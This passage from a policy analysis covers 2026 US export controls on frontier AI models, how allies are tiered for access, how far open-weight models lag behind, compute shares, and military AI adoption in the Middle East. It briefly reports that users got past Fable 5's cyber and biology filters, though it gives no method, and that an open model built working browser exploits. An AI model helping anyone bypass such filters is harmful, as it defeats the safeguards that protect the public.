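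Access also depended on the supplier. The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. ENISA also had that model and GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). In November, NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with OpenAI's help, according to *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026). An ally that one company ranks low may get a comparable model from another, unless the government restricts all the companies.

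### Ranking countries by capability

An article in Chicago Policy Review presents these events as the start of a system it calls capability tiering. The 2025 framework ranked countries by how many chips they could buy and whether their companies could hold controlled weights. Under capability tiering, countries would receive different versions of the same hosted model. All would have broad access to ordinary models, but some partners would get the best ones late, with more monitoring or with features missing. Close allies such as Japan, Britain and Australia would bargain for better versions and shorter delays. The article compares this to selling export versions of weapons.

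According to the article, allies will ask what decides their level of access, when the United States can restrict it, and what protects them from a sudden cutoff. Little that happened in 2026 answers these questions. Anthropic has security requirements for its Mythos partners, but nobody has published criteria for ranking countries. The Commerce Department can restore the June controls if "circumstances change", and no ally is known to have a guarantee against that. Leaders at the G7 summit in June discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for advanced models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), but there is no public evidence that they agreed on one.

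Even with clear rules, capability tiers would work only if providers could tell customers apart and keep the weaker version weak, and if allies still valued access that someone else could withdraw.

### Can a provider tell who is using a model?

A provider sees an account, a payment method and a network address, and none of these proves citizenship. It could ask every customer for a passport, as banks do, but that would still miss many users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that other companies build models into their own products, and that automated agents send requests on behalf of people the provider never deals with. A request from an American software firm might come from an employee in Ohio or a customer in Riyadh.

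The June 26 exemption avoided this problem by naming organizations and giving their foreign employees access too. A provider can check one or two hundred organizations individually, so tiers based on approved organizations are practical for the most sensitive models. Tiers based on nationality are not practical for the mass market, because a provider probably can't check each of the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic had offered Fable 5.

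Vetting organizations keeps out ordinary users more reliably than determined ones. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek systematically query its models to copy their abilities. Anthropic does not offer its service in China, so those laboratories had already evaded a country-based ban.

### Does a weaker version stay weaker?

A Saudi pilot had no way to get the detail that the F-15S's radar lacked. Fable 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 in a different way, because it still has the full abilities behind its filters. Anyone who completely bypassed the filters would have something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a general method of doing this, though nobody had by June 30.

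A provider can repair a filter much faster than a manufacturer can modify a delivered aircraft. Anthropic trained a new filter in less than three weeks, and it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, so Fable became less useful to every customer.

Another approach is to weaken the model itself. According to a headline linked in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic experimented with reducing the cyber abilities of an earlier model, Opus 4.7. Users cannot unlock an ability the model never had. But finding a flaw and fixing it take much the same skill, so weakening the model also makes it worse for defenders.

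The filters in Fable 5 cover only a few subjects, chiefly cybersecurity and biology. For logistics, intelligence summaries or ordinary programming, users everywhere got the same underlying model. An Israeli officer and a Saudi officer who planned a supply route with Fable 5 in July would have received the same help. The differences between Fable and Mythos that matter to a military balance are therefore mostly in cyber capability.

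A filtered version also keeps an ally behind only if the ally can't get the missing capabilities elsewhere. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Once one of them publishes the weights of such a model, withholding Mythos 5 from an ally will achieve little.

### What is revocable access worth?

Whether an ally keeps the benefits of a model after losing access depends on how it used the model. The first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and a flaw that a company has repaired stays repaired if the company later loses the model. Three months of access could therefore make an ally's power grid permanently safer. But an operator that relies on the model to detect intrusions every night would lose that protection within hours of an order like that of June 12, perhaps during a crisis, when it needed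 the protection most.

Israel could keep flying its F-35s for some time after an American cutoff, but customers of a hosted model could not keep using it. Sobhan writes that some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch". Chicago Policy Review argues that allies will accept this dependence only while American models are clearly better than the alternatives and the terms are credible.

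Suppliers are also more willing to grant access that they can withdraw, so an ally may get a better model sooner. Fear of leaks to China helped stop the UAE's F-35 purchase, but a hosted model leaves no secret equipment on a foreign base. Its provider can watch how customers use it, which makes it easier to enforce a condition such as ENISA's limit to defensive use.

A defense ministry that cannot risk losing access to a model in wartime would have to ask for the weights. The United States could not recall the weights afterward, so it would have to trust that ministry, and every later government of the country, to keep them safe.

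## How long a lead lasts once capable models spread

One ally can be ahead of another in AI because it has a better model, more computing power to run models, or armed forces that use them better. With fighter aircraft, these kinds of advantages tend to arrive together. Israel got the F-35 in 2016, bought dozens, and has had pilots flying it in combat for years. With AI, a country can have one advantage without the others. Saudi Arabia can download the same open-weight model as Israel on the day it is released, and may come to host more chips than Israel, but its forces could still use them less effectively.

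### The best available model

Any country with the chips to run it can use the best open-weight model. If Washington denies such a country access to the leading hosted models, that country falls behind by about the lag between those models and the best open-weight one. Estimates of this lag therefore show roughly how long Washington could keep one ally ahead of another by withholding a model that is already on the market.

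Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. A model's lag at release is the time between the day a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a general index of AI ability and the day its own weights became public. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

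Raschka finds that no proprietary model had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the general index before September, so Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, must score lower. Less than five months after that release, anyone could download a Chinese model that scored higher than the one Washington's June order had briefly kept from all foreigners.

The general index does not measure the hacking ability that led to the order, and open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared open and closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated network attacks. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. In the simulated attacks it got about as far as a model released almost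 seven months before it. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, is the leading open-weight model in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI.

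A model that is six months behind can still do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 read security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Without human help, it used the fixes to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. It could not do the same to Chrome.

Other estimates measure the lag differently. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score and averages the lag over the first months of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

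| What the estimate compares | Source | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, December 3, 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| General index, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Secret tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |
| Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |
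| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months |

The gap between public and secret tests is a reason to treat the lower figures with care. Developers can train on public questions, or similar ones, which can raise a model's score more than its underlying ability. A ministry that chose an open-weight model by its published scores might find it several months further behind the leading models than it expected.

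All these methods also measure the lead from the date a company releases a closed model, although the company may have had the model for some time. Raschka acknowledges this limit. Washington could in principle share an unreleased model with one ally, and that ally's lead would then be longer than any figure in the table.

The estimates also differ on the trend. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and has since narrowed. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag widened slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Mozilla's figures suggest a narrowing lag, because the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. There are no good grounds for expecting that, and AISI warns that its result does not predict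 whether open models will match the jump in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026.

### How followers catch up

Followers have an easier task than leaders because they know that something can be done and can often see how. They also have three shortcuts, and each affects the lag differently.

The most common shortcut for imitators is distillation, or training on the leading model's answers, which spares them much of the trial and error behind the original. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, with about the same performance. Many people believe that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, through distillation or conversations at Silicon Valley parties. A staged release like that of Mythos Preview delays distillation, because imitators can't train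 on the answers of a model they can't query.

Stealing a model's weights immediately removes the lag for that model, though it doesn't show the thief how to build the next one. The risk of theft grows with the number of people who hold a copy. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers whose applications it approved, and about a week later someone posted them on an internet forum. LLaMA was far less sensitive than Mythos, so Meta guarded it less closely, but giving weights to several allied governments would carry the same kind of risk.

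Published research spreads capability more slowly, and it helps everyone. The CNAS report cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months, which is an eightfold drop in two years. At that rate, a country held to the January 2025 framework's cap of 50,000 H100s could after two years train a model that needed 400,000 at the start.

Closed developers have one advantage that may be harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that they could continuously improve their models by training on feedback from their users. Developers of downloadable models have less feedback to learn from because they never see most of their users.

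### What a falling price does in two years and in five

A given level of AI ability also becomes cheaper once someone has reached it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that the price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

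At that rate the price falls 169-fold in two years and about 370,000-fold in five. Suppose it would cost an intelligence service $1 million today to have a model sort an archive of intercepted messages to a given standard. The table compares the 13-fold yearly fall with a 3.2-fold one, which *The Price of Progress*, discussed below, quotes for one set of competition mathematics problems.

| Time from now | What takes about that long | Cost if prices fall 13-fold a year | Cost if prices fall 3.2-fold a year |
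|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | The gap between a report on Israel's edge and its re-evaluation | $5,900 | $96,000 |
| 4 years | The gap between two full reports | $35 | $9,200 |
| 5 years | The wait for Saudi Arabia's first F-35, at the earliest | $2.70 | $2,800 |

On the faster path, a small militia could afford a job that only a rich state would pay for now, and it could do so before officials next reassessed the military balance. Even on the slower path, the cost would fall by nine-tenths in that time. A report every four years can keep up with fighter jet transfers, but a report on which Middle Eastern states could afford a given AI capability would be out of date within months.

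The two-year figure is a reasonable guess, but the five-year figure is little more than an extrapolation. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of ability falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors arrive. If the price fell 169-fold in the first two years and 4.7-fold in each of the next three, the total fall would be about 17,500-fold, a twentieth of what simple extrapolation gives. The $1 million job would then cost $57, or more if the decline slowed further.

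The detailed data also cover only about three years, with coarser evidence back to late 2021, so nobody has yet tracked the price of one advanced ability for five years. Estimates of how fast prices fall vary greatly with the test and the method, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. The tests also use small, well-defined questions with known answers. An intelligence service must also pay people to prepare the archive and check the results, and their salaries won't fall along with the price of AI.

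Falling prices alone do not bring followers level with leaders. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) points out that the leading models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance, and concludes that open models threaten the makers of leading models less than it seems. The same holds between states, since cheap models give a weaker state new abilities while a stronger one spends the same money on something better. Whether the stronger state loses anything depends on how the models are used. In a contest between two intelligence staffs, being ahead may be what matters. But if a neighbor only needs a model good enough to break into a power grid, the stronger state's better model helps only if that state has already used it to fix the grid's weaknesses.

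### The computing power to run it

Running a model takes chips as well as its weights. Ergo appears from its full name to have about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each they fill 1.1 terabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single running copy needs at least 14 chips, or in practice two servers of eight. Almost any government can afford that. Smaller models need much less hardware. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less.

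Running a model at scale takes many more chips than running a single copy. The approval that the Saudi firm Humain received in November 2025 covered the equivalent of at least 70,000 H100s, enough to run more than 4,000 copies of Ergo at once. A state with that much computing power could have models watch every camera on a border and read every intercepted message, while a state with two servers would have to choose which cameras and messages to cover.

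These differences in scale are large and change more slowly than differences between models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, leaving 18 percent for everyone else. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of that of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese company Moonshot is about three months behind the best closed model, while China has about a seventh of America's computing power.

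A lead in computing power can last for years even if China's stock grows faster than America's. If China starts with a seventh of the American stock, and the American stock triples every year, China needs nearly three years to catch up when its own stock grows six-fold a year and nearly seven when it grows four-fold. A rival can copy a model's answers over the internet, but it has to buy or make every chip. CNAS calls computing power "significantly more controllable" than algorithms because it is physical and has a narrow supply chain. Smugglers still get some chips through. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia.

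A country keeps its lead in chips only if it keeps buying them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, roughly 70 percent of the stock is less than a year old, so a country that stopped buying would lose about 70 percent of its share in a year. For the same reason, a latecomer with money and permission to buy can gain share quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that new capacity has grown more slowly since 2024, with quarterly sales up about 2.5-fold a year. This slowdown makes a lead somewhat more durable.

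The newest chips widen the gap by more than their official ratings suggest. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that raw computing power, counted in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold, while the capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold over the same period. Agents need fast memory and fast links between chips as well as arithmetic, but TPP, the measure in the American export rules, counts only arithmetic. Two countries with equal TPP could therefore differ widely in how many agents they can run if one has last year's chips and the other this year's.

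Demand may make owning chips even more valuable. Epoch AI warns of a probable near-term shortage of computing power, particularly for agents, that would raise the price of the best models. In a crisis, a state with its own data centers would not have to bid against commercial customers. But a lead in computing power gives little protection against a neighbor that only needs to break into one particular system. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack on a network costs about $46 to run with GLM-5.2.

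In the Middle East, Israel's neighbors may well hold the lead in computing power. Israeli companies can buy advanced chips without a license, but the Gulf states have more money and electricity. Zalayat puts their sovereign wealth at roughly $3.5 trillion and reports that Humain plans more than six gigawatts of computing capacity over the next decade, on top of the five-gigawatt site planned in Abu Dhabi. Much of this capacity will serve American technology companies, so a Gulf government may not be able to use it for military work. But because it will be on Gulf soil, the government would be in a strong position to ask for some of it in an emergency.

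### Putting it to military use

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz tries to explain why some countries get more than others out of a technology that many can buy. Horowitz argues that a military needs two things to adopt a major innovation. The first is money, and the cost falls if civilian industry already makes the equipment. The second is organizational capital, the ability to change how a force trains, promotes people and fights. Horowitz looks for it in forces that spend on experiments, define their main task broadly, and have not grown old and set in their habits.

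Adoption-capacity theory predicts that a cheap innovation that fits existing habits will spread quickly, so the first user gains little. An expensive innovation that fits existing habits favors rich states, a cheap but disruptive one favors newcomers, and one that is both expensive and disruptive stays with a few. Aircraft carriers are an example of the last kind. Britain pioneered them, but its navy treated them largely as scouts and support for battleships, while the United States and Japan built fleets around them.

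Open-weight models make AI cheaper to adopt, but the chips needed for large-scale use keep that use expensive. Free weights also do little to reduce the organizational work. A headquarters still has to connect the model to its own data, decide which answers an officer may act on, and find people who can tell when the model is wrong. In a 2018 article, Horowitz argued that military uses of AI derived from commercial products will spread fast, and that first movers will keep their advantage longer in purely military uses.

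General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, improve for decades and are used in almost every industry. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that gained most from them were those that spread them most widely, and that inventing them first or dominating one prominent industry mattered less. Around 1900 Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead as it spread machine tools and standardized production through many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe apply the argument to war. They find that electricity changed armed forces broadly but slowly, and that the change depended on civilian industry.

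Project Maven fits Horowitz's account. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to use software to find objects in drone video. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied how an army corps had used Maven in repeated exercises since 2020, with soldiers and programmers changing the software together. About 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Image recognition was available to anyone by 2017, so most of those years went into data, training and new procedures. A neighbor that bought the same software would not get the same result immediately.

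Israel's experience supports both writers. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the military's general staff, said in 2023 that a system for recommending targets in Gaza had raised the number produced from about 50 a year to 100 a day. That took engineers and a force willing to reorganize its intelligence work around software. The New York Times reported in 2025 that reservists who worked at Google, Microsoft and Meta had helped military intelligence develop AI tools during the war. Israel could call up people whom its technology industry had already trained, much as Ding would predict.

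Neither case shows that more output means better results. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the magazine, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, and the military knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The military denied using AI to identify militants and called the system a database. If the report is accurate, the military adopted the technology faster than it learned to check it. Israel's technical lead over Hamas did not prevent the attack of October 7, 2023.

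The cases are also weak evidence of how long a lead lasts, because neither country was fighting an enemy with the same models, chips and data. Using AI skills also depends partly on the supplier. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The unit's staff kept their skills but had to move that work elsewhere.

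The Gulf states' prospects differ under the two theories. Zalayat reports an acute shortage of skilled people, which forces governments to import experts who might leave in a crisis. On Ding's account, this shortage could hold the Gulf back for decades, although Saudi Arabia says it will train 100,000 specialists by 2030 and the UAE opened an AI university in 2020. Their prospects are better on Horowitz's account because Gulf governments have money and can reorganize by decree, and in the UAE one member of the ruling family oversees both AI and security. They may also be able to buy some of the skill they lack, since Saudi Arabia already depends on contractors to keep its fighter jets flying.

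War can shorten the process. In 2024 Russia began using drones in Ukraine that are guided through a thin fiber-optic cable, so jamming cannot stop them. By early 2025 Ukraine was flying its own. Both armies had strong reason to learn quickly and could study captured examples. Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which Iran attacked in 2026, now have a stronger reason to learn to use what they have bought.

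## How allies respond to being ranked lower

A friendly state that Washington ranks below another can buy from a different supplier, bargain for a better rank, build its own systems or accept the lower rank. The first three can all narrow the gap between the two states, so the lower-ranked state's choice affects how long the ranking lasts.

The political scientist Glenn Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described two fears among allies: abandonment, the fear that a partner will not keep its promises, and entrapment, the fear that a partner will drag them into a conflict over interests they do not share. A state that ties itself closely to its partner lowers the risk of abandonment but raises the risk of entrapment.

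Access to American AI creates similar fears of abandonment and entrapment. A government that relies on an American model can lose it within hours, as happened in June 2026. To keep the model, it may have to join an American quarrel by breaking with China, or change its own laws. Washington has reason to fear both as well. Zalayat writes that Gulf rulers host American data centers partly in the hope that the United States will then have to defend them, as it once defended their oil.

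Snyder adds that a state has more bargaining power over an ally when its commitment is weak and ambiguous. Washington therefore gains leverage by leaving allies unsure what they will get, but that uncertainty also gives them more reason to look for other suppliers.

Snyder also argues that these fears are milder when two great powers dominate the world. Smaller allies depend on one of them for protection and cannot easily change sides, so they can quarrel with their protector without breaking up the alliance, as NATO members did in the early 1980s. AI also has two leading powers. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told G7 leaders in June 2026 that democracies should produce the second most capable AI as well as the first, according to Newsday (2026). If Snyder's argument also applies to AI, allies ranked low are likely to complain loudly but seldom leave.

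### What allies said in 2025 and 2026

Israeli politicians protested when the January 2025 framework put their country in the middle tier. A committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, held an emergency meeting. Its chair, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, warned that the limits could undermine Israel's "strategic edge", according to Ynetnews' *Left out of the future*. She was complaining about Israel's own access, although the same rule capped Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Israel's defense establishment rushed to buy chips before the rule took effect, and a Defense Ministry official said the Israeli and US governments were discussing the limits.

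In the Israeli commentary *Chaos in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies*, Yudilevich (2025) was surprised not to find Israel among America's closest allies and expected "a loud sigh of relief" if Trump dropped the rule.

The law firm Steptoe (2025) reports that the tiers aggravated Poland as well as Israel. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicted that Poland and the Baltic states would feel the slight "bitterly" because they had strongly supported American security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Neither source quotes a Polish official. The European Commission, however, publicly objected to the limits on some EU member states.

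CSIS suggests that Switzerland was in the middle tier because of its neutrality. If so, the Swiss could have moved up only by abandoning a policy they have followed for two centuries.

Sources disagree about the Gulf's reaction. CSIS expected the UAE to welcome the framework's clarity, since Gulf buyers had previously needed a license for any purchase of advanced chips. CFR's *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025) describes many middle-tier states, particularly the Gulf powers, as "furious". The framework made small purchases easier for them, but its caps were far below what they hoped to buy.

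The order of June 12, 2026 caused a wider outcry because it also cut off the allies in the old top tier. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, President Emmanuel Macron called it "strictly nationalist", though he was glad that American officials recognized the dangers of the most advanced models. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). A European Commission spokesman told Al Jazeera that any solution should not be "discriminatory against partners" (Dominican Republic Post, 2026, *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances*). A German member of the European Parliament said Washington viewed Europe "as an enemy" (Bergen and Nussbaum, *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*).

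Allied governments acted more cautiously than they spoke. Diplomats told Reuters that leaders were discussing an exemption for a limited number of partners (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). They raised it mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (The Nightly, *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*). The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to set rules for AI, and Canada supported it, but the meeting produced nothing binding (Constantin, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, 2026).

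Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that in late June, with the order still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. This is what we would expect from Snyder's argument.

The protests probably did little to end the order. Lutnick first eased it for American organizations, then lifted it in return for commitments from Anthropic.

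### Buying from someone else

Gulf states have long bought elsewhere what the United States would not sell them. The cases below come largely from Defense One's *China gains, US loses ground in Mideast arms market*, and most had little to do with Israel.

| Buyer | What it did not get from the United States | Main obstacle | What it bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | More F-15s, mid-1980s | Expected opposition in Congress | British Tornado strike aircraft |
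| Saudi Arabia | Ballistic missiles | American policy against spreading missiles | Chinese DF-3 and DF-21 missiles |
| Saudi Arabia | MQ-9 Reaper armed drones | American limits on exporting large armed drones | Chinese CH-4 and Wing Loong drones |
| UAE | F-35s, 2021 | Safeguards against China | 80 French Rafale fighters for $19 billion |

The UAE also needed to replace its aging French Mirage fighters, so it might have bought Rafales even with F-35s on the way.

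Defense One argues that the United States has lost much of its position in the Middle East because of Israel's qualitative military edge (QME). It cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures showing that the region's share of American arms exports fell from 50 percent in 2014–18 to 38 percent in 2019–23. Defense One calls the QME restrictions "a major factor" in this decline but offers no evidence.

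The Middle East's share of American arms exports fell from 50 to 38 percent, but exports to the region fell by only about 11 percent, because total American arms exports grew by 17 percent between the two periods, according to SIPRI (38 percent of 117 is about 44.5, compared with 50 percent of 100). The region's arms imports from all suppliers fell by 12 percent over the same years, so the United States kept about the same share of the Middle Eastern market while its sales grew elsewhere.

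American manufacturers may still have lost particular orders because of the QME restrictions, but the figures don't show buyers leaving in large numbers. Other suppliers also restrict what they sell. France delivered Egypt's Rafales without long-range Meteor missiles, and Defense One expects similar limits on any Eurofighters that Italy sells to Egypt.

Being able to buy elsewhere can still help a buyer bargain. In 2020 General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, said he did not want partners there turning to China or Russia for weapons. The New Arab's *Will growing Gulf-US security ties impact Israel's qualitative military edge?* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia explored buying 100 KAAN stealth fighters from Turkey in January 2025. The Saudis were asking Trump for F-35s at about the same time.

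Chinese suppliers already have a large presence in the Gulf's AI sector. Zalayat reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent provide cloud services and data infrastructure in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar. Their products cost tens of percent less than American ones and usually come without conditions on human rights or military use. A Gulf ministry can also download a Chinese open-weight model without asking permission.

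Chips are much harder to replace. CSIS estimated in early 2025 that Huawei's Ascend 910B performed 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, against 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's Blackwell. It also cited Epoch AI's finding that only two of 263 AI models with known hardware had used Ascend chips. China was on course to make about 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of 2025, while American companies planned to install 14.3 million faster processors in the United States alone. With so few chips, China would probably supply its own companies before foreign customers. CSIS warned that the gap might narrow in the medium term, so these figures are a less reliable guide to 2030.

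Buying from China also carries risks. A Chinese cloud company can cut off a customer just as an American one can. China cannot recall a downloaded model, but Chinese developers could stop publishing new ones. The larger risk for the Gulf states is losing American chips. Before approving Blackwell chips for Saudi Arabia and the UAE in 2025, Washington required both countries to keep the chips physically separate from any system that used Huawei technology.

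### Bargaining for a better rank

The UAE got its better rank by giving up part of its relationship with China. In 2022, according to Zalayat, American officials discovered that Huawei had received technology from the Emirati company G42 and that it had helped China improve missiles that threaten American aircraft. Under American pressure, the UAE agreed to end G42's ties with Huawei. According to CFR, G42 also had to remove its Chinese hardware before Microsoft could invest in it in 2024. Emirati officials later described this as a decision to "go all-in" on American technology. Large chip approvals followed, and in July 2026 the UAE joined the most favored country group.

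The UAE could bargain because Washington needed something from it too. Snyder observes that a stronger ally depends less directly on its partner but still has a strategic interest in keeping that partner away from a rival. In the Gulf, Washington wants to keep Chinese companies out. American technology companies also want the region's cheap electricity, and Trump wants its investment. The New Arab reports pledges to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States from the UAE, $1.2 trillion from Qatar and $600 billion from Saudi Arabia. Andreas Krieg of King's College London told the outlet that Gulf states now expect technology transfer, local weapons production and even formal security guarantees in return.

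Few other countries can bargain like this. Poland had no Chinese partnership as useful as G42's to give up, and it could not offer trillions of dollars. An ally that was loyal from the start may therefore have less to trade than one that kept ties with China. This gives middle-tier states a reason to keep some of those ties for a later negotiation. Zalayat finds that all three Gulf states still hedge between the United States and China.

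European governments have bargained with less success. On July 1, 2026, the European Commission said it looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and a delegation was in the United States to plan a regular dialogue on technology. The EU already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. But an EU spokesman told Axios that European legislation was not up for negotiation, which ruled out a concession the Trump administration wanted.

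Smaller powers could bargain together. Before the June order, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed that Canada, Britain and other European countries join with Japan and South Korea to share computing power and use their companies' place in the supply chain as leverage. Some of these companies make machines and memory that American chip designers need. No such coalition has yet won its members better access to American models.

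### Building their own

The Gulf states have tried to make their own weapons as well as buy them. Saudi Arabia now produces solid-fuel ballistic missiles with Chinese technical help, and the Emirati arms group EDGE is expanding abroad. These industries give both governments a fallback, but neither country makes a fighter that could replace the F-35.

Governments began paying for their own AI well before June 2026, and the order gave them another reason to do so. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, counts some 46 countries funding about 135 "sovereign AI" projects. The term covers models, data centers and cloud services that a foreign government cannot easily cut off.

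France reacted fastest. Four days after the order, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the civil service would use a tool based on models from Mistral, a French company. "We cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners," he said, according to Bergen and Nussbaum. Lecornu also said a French company would replace the American firm Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency. Palantir replied that its contract, renewed in late 2025 for several years, remained in force.

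The European Commission had already proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies, and plans for very large data centers that it calls gigafactories. Critics told Stargardter that Europe was still years behind its American rivals.

According to CFR's *Canada's AI Playbook*, Canada has committed to spend C$2 billion, while Meta is putting C$13 billion into a single data center in Alberta. The playbook notes that computing power a country owns is harder for foreigners to restrict, but will probably be smaller and more expensive than what it could rent from American companies. Money spent on it also can't go toward helping Canadian businesses use AI.

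The wealthy Gulf states Saudi Arabia and the UAE have developed open-source language models and keep their data in clouds they control. But Zalayat concludes that their AI industries will depend on imported hardware for the foreseeable future. The same is true of Europe and Canada, so "sovereign" AI usually means that a government owns American chips instead of renting them.

Owning the chips gives an ally some protection. In June 2026, a French ministry running a downloaded model on its own Nvidia chips would have been unaffected. Washington could refuse to sell it more chips, but that would hurt only gradually.

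CSIS says that people who assume countries must side with either the United States or China overlook the possibility of this kind of modest independence. Some middle-tier countries might pool their computing resources, build on open models and design simpler chips for particular industrial jobs, perhaps with RISC-V, a free design standard that needs no American license. CSIS acknowledges that most RISC-V AI chips are at an early stage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that together they can keep some freedom to choose.

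There is reason to doubt that anger will turn into investment. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance. European leaders were furious then too, and German Chancellor Angela Merkel called for a European internet. European courts have since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, but American companies still dominate cloud computing in Europe. Kerry's lesson is that distrust endured, but thirteen years of it did not produce a European replacement for those companies.

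### Why most allies accept their place

For decades, Gulf governments accepted weaker weapons than Israel's because they expected the United States to defend them. Zalayat describes an informal exchange in which the Gulf provided steady supplies of oil and the United States provided security, most clearly in the 1991 Gulf War. The exchange weakened in 2019, when Washington did not respond to an Iranian attack on Saudi oil facilities. The Gulf states have turned to AI partly to become valuable enough to regain that protection.

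Israel has accepted sales to its neighbors on similar terms, in return for compensation. The New Arab quotes Francesco Schiavi, a non-resident fellow at the Middle East Institute of Switzerland, who thinks Washington now also compensates the Gulf states by offering upgrades and local production in place of the systems it withholds.

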